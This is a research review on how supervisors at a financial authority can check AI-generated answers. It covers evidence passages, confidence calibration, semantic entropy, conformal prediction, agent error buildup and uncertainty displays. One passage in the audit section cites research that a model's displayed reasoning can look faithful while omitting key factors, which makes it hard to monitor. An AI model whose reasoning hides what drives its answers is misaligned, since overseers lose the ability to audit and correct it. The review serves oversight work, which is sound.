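If 10 of 100 entries were wrong and these rates held, people with passages would flag 8 of the errors and raise 14 false alarms, while people with explanations would flag 4 errors and raise 2 false alarms. After a false alarm, a supervisor only has to look at the document again, but a missed error may end up in an inspection report. For most supervisory work, the passages are probably worth the extra false alarms.

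The comparison puts written explanations at some disadvantage because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every entry, although its explanations sometimes gave reasons against wrong ones anyway. They also introduced the errors deliberately, since the AI's original entries were all correct. They excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the aid, so the results describe reviewers who consult it. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, though the advantage over passages was not statistically significant. A supervisor who asks for all of a bank's breaches is asking for a list, and a breach missing from the three passages will be hard to notice.

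Other experiments with retrieved evidence had broadly similar results. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that locates the evidence for an answer on the web page. People judged right answers correctly 86% of the time with the extension, compared with 71% without it, and wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 60%. The extension helped them confirm right answers about 11 seconds faster, but they spent about the same time on wrong ones.

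Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people two answers from retrieval-augmented systems, one objectively better than the other, and asked them to choose the more trustworthy one. Information about an answer's sources, grounding or coverage helped them choose the better one, but clear wording and prior knowledge also influenced them. Supervisors usually see one answer at a time, which makes a weak answer harder to recognise.

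Highlighting can mislead as well as help. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers against legal, financial and other documents and found long source passages hard to use without highlights. One participant also said that evidence felt more trustworthy when it contained the keywords from the question and answer, but a passage can contain them all without supporting the answer.

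Palod and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's answers better when they see arguments against an answer as well as for it. Participants judged answers to science and mathematics exam problems that most of them could not solve, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
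| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper claims that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its own figures, false trust was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. The two-sided arguments look promising, but each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers. A seven-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for it.

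None of the larger experiments tested professionals on documents from their own field. Irons and colleagues expect that experts who care about the data might be less likely to accept a model's explanation. That is plausible, but an expert who has a hundred entries to check also has more reason to hurry than a volunteer who has fifteen.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It gives the example of an AI that says a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see in seconds whether it runs through a wall. Many explanations don't allow this kind of check. For example, a user can learn from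 a list of factors what a model considered when it predicted that someone would commit a crime, but not whether the prediction is correct.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five, people with AI explanations clearly did better than either people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation made the answer easier to verify. In the other 24, the explanations did not make the answer easier to verify and brought no clear gain. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced them.

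*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which people used explanations more, and overrelied less, when the task was hard to do alone. Overreliance rose when the explanation was difficult to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. Overreliance is therefore partly a choice about effort, and staff with a backlog may make the same choice.

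A check that costs less than doing the task again can still cost too much. Let c be the time the check takes, p the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that the check reveals the error, and L the time lost if nobody finds it. Checking saves time on average only if

$$c < p\,q\,L$$

Suppose that a supervisor needs two minutes to open Article 40 and check the tool's answer against it. One answer in 50 is wrong, the check reveals half of the errors, and she spends an hour correcting each error she misses. Checking saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60, or 0.6 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so she saves time by not checking. If the authority as a whole loses ten hours to the same error, checking saves it an average of six minutes, and the authority would want her to check. Telling her to be careful does not change this difference, but if the check took 20 seconds,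 it would save her time too.

Differences in effort may also explain why people open evidence in some experiments and ignore it in others. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link, which would have taken them to another website, and they earned the same $3.75 either way. In Warren and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants in a fact-checking task could click to open two passages for each claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants opened the passages less often when they also had a written explanation, which may have seemed an easier substitute.

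Irons and colleagues' results show that an explanation can be quick to read without being quick to verify. Their written explanations took the least time and let the most errors through. Something similar may apply to agents that analyse data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people rated wrong claims as less accurate when each claim was linked to the analysis step behind it than when they saw the program code. The code may contain the full calculation, but few people can check it quickly.

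If the AI says that no path through the maze exists, it has nothing to draw, and the person has to search the whole maze. This limit matters in supervision too. The answer to the outage question depends on two claims, "The circular sets a limit of 24 hours" and "No later amendment changes this." A source link lets the reader confirm the first with one click, but checking the second still requires a search for later amendments.

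### Audit, contesting a decision and finding faults

Explanations have uses besides helping a reviewer judge an individual answer. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that an accurate account of a model's process may help developers find faults or predict how the model will perform on new cases.

A record of the retrieved passages is already useful for finding faults. Suppose staff have reported 60 wrong answers. If the right passage was missing from the prompt in 45 of them, the authority should repair the search before it pays for a better language model. This pattern is visible only across many answers, and someone reading the logs can find it even if they caught none of the errors when they occurred.

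Displayed reasoning can help here too. If it mentions a repealed circular, a developer knows to investigate that circular, though the circular may still have influenced the answer without being mentioned. *Lie to Me* describes research which found that a model's reasoning can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

An auditor may spend an afternoon on a case that took the supervisor five minutes, so she needs the record to be complete more than she needs it to be quick to read. The authority should therefore store the question, the search results, and the versions of the documents and the model. A rationale written by the model is a poor substitute for this record, and a bare link may lead to a page that has changed.

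A firm that wants to contest a decision needs a reason that the authority is prepared to defend and that is specific enough for someone to prove wrong. For this purpose, the reason doesn't have to match the model's computation. If a letter tells the small payment firm only that it reported its outage late, the firm may pay a fine without learning why. If the letter states that the limit is four hours and names the amendment, the firm can reply that this limit applies only to large firms.

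## Estimating when an answer or an agent's step is likely to be wrong

If one answer in 50 is wrong, a two-minute check of Article 40 takes the supervisor more time than it saves. If she knew that this answer had a 30% chance of being wrong, the same check would save her nine minutes on average (0.3 × 0.5 × 60). With an estimate for each answer, she could decide which sources to open. Software can derive the estimate from the probabilities of the words, a confidence figure in the model's output, agreement between repeated answers, or a separate check of the retrieved passages.

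### Calibration error, coverage and error

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and 800 of the answers are right. The authority releases only the 700 answers with the highest confidence and passes the other 300 questions to staff. Of the 700, 630 are right. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is now 70%, and the error rate among released answers has fallen from 20% to 10%.

Of the 300 withheld answers, 130 are wrong and 170 are right, so more than half of the extra work for staff goes to questions the system had answered correctly. Withholding 300 answers at random would have left the error rate at 20%, while a perfect signal would have brought it to zero. The authority can also move the threshold. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors, so the authority might set coverage at 90% for background notes but only 50% for letters to firms.

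This use of confidence requires only that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A supervisor who reads "95%" on her screen also needs the figure to be true. Expected calibration error measures how far it is from being true. Software sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

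Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose the 700 released answers had an average confidence of 95% and the 300 withheld ones 60%. Their accuracies were 90% and about 57%, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.033, or 4.5 percentage points. The result depends partly on how many groups the evaluator chooses.

A system that attaches "80%" to all 1,000 answers, 800 of which are right, has a calibration error of zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which 300 to withhold. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1. If the system in the example gave the 700 answers the same high score and the 300 the same low score, its AUROC would be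 about 0.72, counting ties as half.

Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. If past answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 70% of the time, software can display 70% instead. This correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't make a weak signal better at finding errors.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If "24" has a probability of 0.90 and "hours" then has a probability of 0.98, the answer "24 hours" has a probability of about 0.88. Software can read these probabilities while the model writes, so this estimate takes almost no extra computation.

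The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens at 0.98 each give only 0.36, although no single token was doubtful. Averaging over the tokens reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The probability also depends on wording. If the model divides its probability between "24 hours" (0.45), "one day" (0.30) and "within a day" (0.20), each phrase looks doubtful, although 95% of the probability is on the same meaning.

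Many vendors do not give customers these probabilities. An authority can run the finished answer through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a confidence figure along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions were divided equally among physical scenes, calculations, particular words in well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

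The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models tested did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time, so an authority can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated.

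The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as how well confidence matches accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models and people. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% of the questions right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and the model 0.143. The volunteer's confidence figures therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's did.

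The mix of questions probably makes the models look better than they would in supervision. A model can do well by giving high confidence to calculations and 25% to questions about kiosks. Questions about reporting deadlines are much more alike, so the model would have to tell right answers from wrong ones within the same kind of question.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. If a model states 75% confidence on hard questions but gets only half of them right, an authority that releases every answer above 70% would release the wrong half too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research that rated stated confidence invalid as a signal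 in all seven leading models examined. It also reports that a measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. An authority with access to both should probably start with the token-based measure.

### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model's answer is a guess, asking again may produce a different one. Software can therefore ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

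It first groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "24 hours" and "one day" do. "Four hours for large firms and 24 for others" implies that small firms have 24 hours, but "24 hours for every firm" does not imply a four-hour limit, so these two go into separate groups. Semantic entropy then measures the spread over the groups. In the simple version set out in *HalluScan* (2026), p_k is the share of answers in group k:

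$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose that of ten answers to the outage question, six say 24 hours for every firm, three give the correct rule and one says 72 hours. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A value of 0.90 would be a good reason to open the sources.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, and 0.70 for a method that shows the model its own answer and reads the probability of the word "True". A version that needs only the text of the answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, so semantic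 entropy also works with closed models.

The software can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different and flagged a correct answer as likely wrong. More seriously, semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between attempts, so it is zero if a model has learned something false and repeats it ten times.

Most of these tests gave the models no documents, and retrieval weakens the method. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) examined cases in which uncertainty should rise after the system adds retrieved passages, but semantic entropy fell in all nine comparisons. This is probably because every attempt draws on the same text, so the answers agree more whether or not the text is right.

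Longer texts need an extra stage. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim could answer, and generated three new answers to every question. An inspection report with 30 claims would need at least 90 extra answers. That might be acceptable for a report that takes weeks, but not for a chat.

### Whether the passages are enough to answer from

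A retrieval assistant can also check whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible, definite answer. In the Article 40 example, a passage that gives the €1 million limit is insufficient unless the context also includes the firm's existing debt of €700,000. Passages that contradict each other are also insufficient, unless they show which one applies.

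The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so software can apply it to a live question. Joren and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the definition and one worked example, and the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The sample is small, but they made the cases difficult by including passages that mention the right names without answering the question.

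They then used this rater to sort questions from three public collections and examined how different models responded. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Retrieval seems to make this more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of the fall is welcome, because many passages did contain the answer. But even with sufficient passages, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined, so better search alone will not remove the errors.

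When the passages were insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, from memory, inference or luck. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against declining all such questions. They propose guided abstention, which combines the rater's yes-or-no judgement of whether the passages are sufficient with the model's own confidence figure. A simple statistical model, fitted on past answers, turns the two into a risk score, and the system declines when the risk is above a chosen threshold.

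Compared with confidence alone at the same coverage, the combination raised the share of released answers that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points for several models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than five points at about 70% coverage on one collection. In the example of 1,000 questions, a five-point gain would cut the wrong answers among the 700 from 70 to 35. But for the small model Gemma on the hardest collection, the rater's verdict added nothing. The experiments used short factual questions and models from 2024, and did not test summaries, which make up much of what supervisors ask for.

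An authority may also prefer the stricter policy that Joren and colleagues reject, under which the tool declines to answer from memory. A supervisor who must cite the rule in a letter has limited use for a correct answer from memory, so she loses less when the tool declines than someone asking a trivia question would.

Neither rule helps when the 2025 amendment is missing. The definition includes passages that support a wrong answer, and the 2021 circular gives a definite one, "24 hours". The model would probably assign that answer high token probabilities, state high confidence in it and repeat it when asked again, so only an outside source, such as a register of amendments, would expose the error.

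### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The methods described so far produce scores with no guarantee of how often the answer is right. Conformal prediction uses such a score to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate.

Suppose an authority has 99 past questions with settled answers. For each question, software records how much confidence the system gave to the right answer. It sorts these 99 figures from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 15%. For a new question, it then returns every candidate answer with a confidence of at least 15%. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. In general, for an accepted failure rate α,

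$$\Pr(\text{right answer is in the set}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee. "Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions the system answers. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores produce large sets. A set that contains only "24 hours" is useful, while one that also contains 4, 48 and 72 hours mainly shows that a person should check the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a robot planner called KnowNo that acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

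The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so an authority can't assume it holds for its most difficult cases. If nine questions in ten are easy and their sets contain the right answer 94.4% of the time, the average is still 90% even when the sets for the hard questions contain it only 50% of the time.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new question with any of the old ones would not change the statistics. A new amendment breaks this condition. The 99 settled answers date from when the 2021 circular was right, so the system may now give high confidence to an answer that has become wrong. New kinds of question have a similar effect, for example when staff who used to ask about banks start asking about payment firms.

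Some systems apply the method to the search itself, setting the similarity threshold so that the search keeps the supporting passage at least 90% of the time. According to Lin and colleagues, this guarantee can weaken when retrieval changes in realistic ways, such as when new documents are added to the collection. The authority can restore the guarantee by collecting fresh questions with settled answers. It needs these most just after a rule has changed, but will have few of them then.

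### Access and cost

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the vendor or an open model | Almost none | Wrong answers the model gives with high probability |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A line of output | Wrong answers to hard questions |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | About ten answers, plus comparing their meanings | Errors that recur in every answer |
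| Probe of internal states | The model's internal states | Almost none after training | Errors on questions unlike those in training |
| Sufficiency check | The question and the passages | One or more calls to a second model | Outdated rules and missing amendments |
| Conformal prediction | A score, plus past questions with known answers | The cost of the score | Errors that follow a change in questions or documents |

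An authority that buys its model as an online service may be limited to the methods that need only text or passages. If it runs an open model on its own servers, it can use all of the methods, including probes, which are small programs that read the model's internal numbers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without generating repeated answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that estimates semantic entropy more efficiently.

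Whichever method it uses, the authority also needs labelled answers to measure calibration and to choose a threshold for a target error rate. Labelling usually takes time from the same experts whose time the tool is meant to save.

### How errors build up over many steps

Even an error rate well below the 5% per step in the earlier ten-step example adds up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all steps are independent and no mistake can be repaired, the probability that 50 steps all succeed is

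$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If each step an agent takes has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is about 37%. This calculation is a useful warning, but real steps are not independent. Suppose an agent writes to 50 firms and each letter has a 1% chance of stating the wrong deadline. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one letter is wrong, and usually only one or two will be. If the agent reads the rule once and uses that reading in every letter, there is a 1% chance that all 50 are wrong; otherwise, all 50 are right. The expected number of wrong letters is 0.5 in both cases, but a supervisor who checks a single letter would discover the shared mistake and would probably miss a separate one.

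Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks such as finding and moving objects. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step in those 20. The actual share was 62%, because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

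Agents can also repair mistakes. If a check after each step caught and fixed 80% of errors, the effective success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.8%, and the probability of a clean run of 50 steps from 61% to about 90%. A check can't fix an error in a letter that has already been sent. Repair also takes steps. In ALFWorld, the same model made its first mistake about a third of the way through the run, when its stated confidence in the action averaged 86%. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later recovered the lost progress, but only 10% of them completed the task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps.

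### An agent's forecast of its own success

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and classified them by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. The source determines the remedy. The agent needs to ask the user if an instruction is ambiguous, search if it lacks knowledge, consult a second source if a database is unreliable, and return to the earlier step if a mistake made there has spread. A single confidence score doesn't show which of these problems the agent has. Agreement among several agents deserves little weight if they all use the same model, because they may make the same mistakes.

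In their own experiments, they had agents estimate at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, then compared these forecasts with the outcomes. They reported the gap between forecasts and outcomes separately for early and late steps, because underconfidence at the start can cancel overconfidence at the end in an overall average. They also compared the forecasts with a simple baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. The tasks came from ALFWorld and from HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

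| Task and model | Tasks completed | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

(The gap is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence.)

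All four agents were overconfident at late steps, though the figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. This is partly because successful runs end early, so most runs still going near the limit are failing, and the forecasts do not fall enough to reflect this.

In ALFWorld, the step count alone predicted success much better than the agents' stated forecasts did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. At 0.29, Llama's forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error almost to zero, but only by turning nearly every forecast into the average success rate. The resulting AUROC was about 0.5, so an authority that looked only at calibration would have given an excellent rating to forecasts that could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

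On HotpotQA, by contrast, where runs lasted about three steps, the step count barely predicted Gemini's success, and the model's own forecasts ranked the runs better. Neither signal is reliable everywhere, so an authority could log both for its own agent and, after a few hundred completed tasks, check which one predicts failure. It should not expect the same numbers, because the tests used puzzles and simulated chores, and only small open models attempted the long tasks.

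The decision about when a person should step in also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, even when the likelihood of a mistake is well estimated.

Repeated sampling might give better forecasts, but it takes a lot of computation for agents. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations for one task. Some steps also can't be repeated as a test because they have effects outside the system. For example, software can compare ten drafts of a letter to a firm, but it can't send the letter ten times to see how often the result is right.

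## Experiments on telling users how unsure the system is

Software can use an uncertainty estimate without showing it to anyone, by withholding doubtful answers. If the supervisor is shown a doubtful answer, the estimate helps only if she also sees it and acts on it. Chatbots rarely display uncertainty estimates, so readers have to judge an answer's reliability from how the text sounds.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

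Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge whether a model's answer is right. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025). GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Participants saw only the question and a written explanation of the answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

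In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates of the models' accuracy were much further off than the models' own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. On the exam questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

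The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' probabilities and people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people did not get from the models' prose.

The calibration gap may be smaller in everyday use. The questions covered low and high model confidence about evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time looks badly overconfident on such questions, but might be about right on easier ones. The mix of questions matters less for the discrimination gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall share of right answers.

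In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. People's confidence followed the wording, but it also rose with length. The extra text did not help them judge which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those with no reasons. Users may therefore trust a retrieval assistant more when it pads its answers, even if the answers are no more accurate.

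Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where it did match, such as those where a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

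### "I'm not sure, but…"

An earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the study of explanations and links let people look for the right answer themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

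| Group | Confidence in the AI (1 to 5) | Agreement with the AI | Final answers right | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 3.95 | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | 3.66 | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 3.80 | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | – | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered confidence in the AI and agreement with it, and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these were not significant. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis.

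The result is surprising because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by getting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when an answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't.

People in the first-person group were also somewhat more cautious about answers without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, they still got about 44% of the questions right, against 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. But caution lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In the impersonal group, people got 95% of those questions right when the AI did not hedge and 83% when it did.

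People without the AI did best, mainly because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their final accuracy would have been about 83% with unhedged AI answers, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% without the AI. Accepting every AI answer would have given 90%, as in the experiment on links.

### Numbers, words and colours

Besides hedges, a screen can show uncertainty with a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", a bar, or words coloured by how uncertain the model was about them.

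*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which speakers tended to prefer words and listeners tended to prefer numbers, although speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis often preferred numbers too. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) gives some reason to use numbers. It found that verbal expressions of uncertainty led to less optimistic evaluations and less rational decisions than numbers did, even after accounting for how people translated the words into probabilities. One possible reason is that "unlikely" draws attention to failure, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to success.

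Numbers, however, can suggest more precision than the system has, and people disagree about what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

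In the main experiment, 5,151 people saw gardening, mathematical or medical answers with various displays of confidence or sources, or with no display. The displays had small effects on people's perceptions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display. The experiment measured opinions, such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it can't show which display leads to better decisions.

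Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, each with an AI answer, and let them open links or search the web. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score, another saw a diagram of scored arguments for and against the answer, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right |
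|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display improved accuracy. The shaded words increased overall agreement with the AI, though a warning should reduce it. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on detecting uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted, which could explain the increase.

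People who saw the diagram opened links for about 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without any display, and searched the web less. They seem to have studied the diagram instead of the evidence. A bank supervisor who did the same with Article 40 would read a score for the statement about the €1 million limit without opening the article.

The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their format. The shading used token probabilities, while the model wrote the other scores itself, so a display may have performed poorly partly because its scores were poor estimates of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not pick answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current tools don't reliably provide them.

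### Less trust, better-placed trust and better decisions

A warning that the tool is unsure can lower users' trust in all of its answers, or only in the wrong ones. It can also improve their final decisions, depending on what they do after they reject an answer. Studies often report one of these outcomes in a way that suggests the others.

In this invented example, a tool gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. Whenever supervisors reject an answer, they look up the rule themselves and find the right answer three times out of four.

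| Screen | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Look-ups | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 16 | 12 | 81 |
| "AI can make mistakes" on every answer | 56 | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Warning on doubtful answers | 72 | 8 | 20 | 87 |

The blanket warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points, so supervisors trust the tool less but are no better at telling when it is wrong. They do 20 more look-ups and end up with one fewer right answer. If every look-up succeeded, the warning would raise the number of right answers from 84 to 88. It can therefore improve decisions when checking is reliable, but it does so inefficiently because most of the extra checks go to answers that were already right.

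Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar trade-off. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally reduced useful reliance as well. The warning helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's, but only on the logic questions. This may be because people can recheck an argument but can't count the beans hidden inside a jar.

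How confident advice appears can also be a poor guide to the quality of the decisions it leads to. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves suggested by an AI. Hedged advice appeared 24.9 points less confident than advice in the visible-board condition, but the two led to decisions of similar quality.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, wording that matched the system's confidence improved people's judgement of which answers were right, but not their decisions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges improved decisions and mainly reduced reliance on wrong answers, although the hedges did not identify which answers were wrong. An authority should therefore measure judgement, decisions and reliance separately, and be particularly careful with a vendor's claim that a display "calibrates trust".

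### Ambiguous words, bad signals and too many warnings

Small differences in wording can change how often people rely on an answer, even when few writers would intend any difference in meaning. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order may be due to chance.

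An authority can reduce the ambiguity by attaching a figure from its own records, such as "of 50 past answers with this score, 30 were right". The supervisor then knows what the percentage counts, though she still can't tell whether the current answer resembles those 50.

A clear signal of how sure a system is can still be wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes research in which models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. If a tool's confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, the authority should probably not display them.

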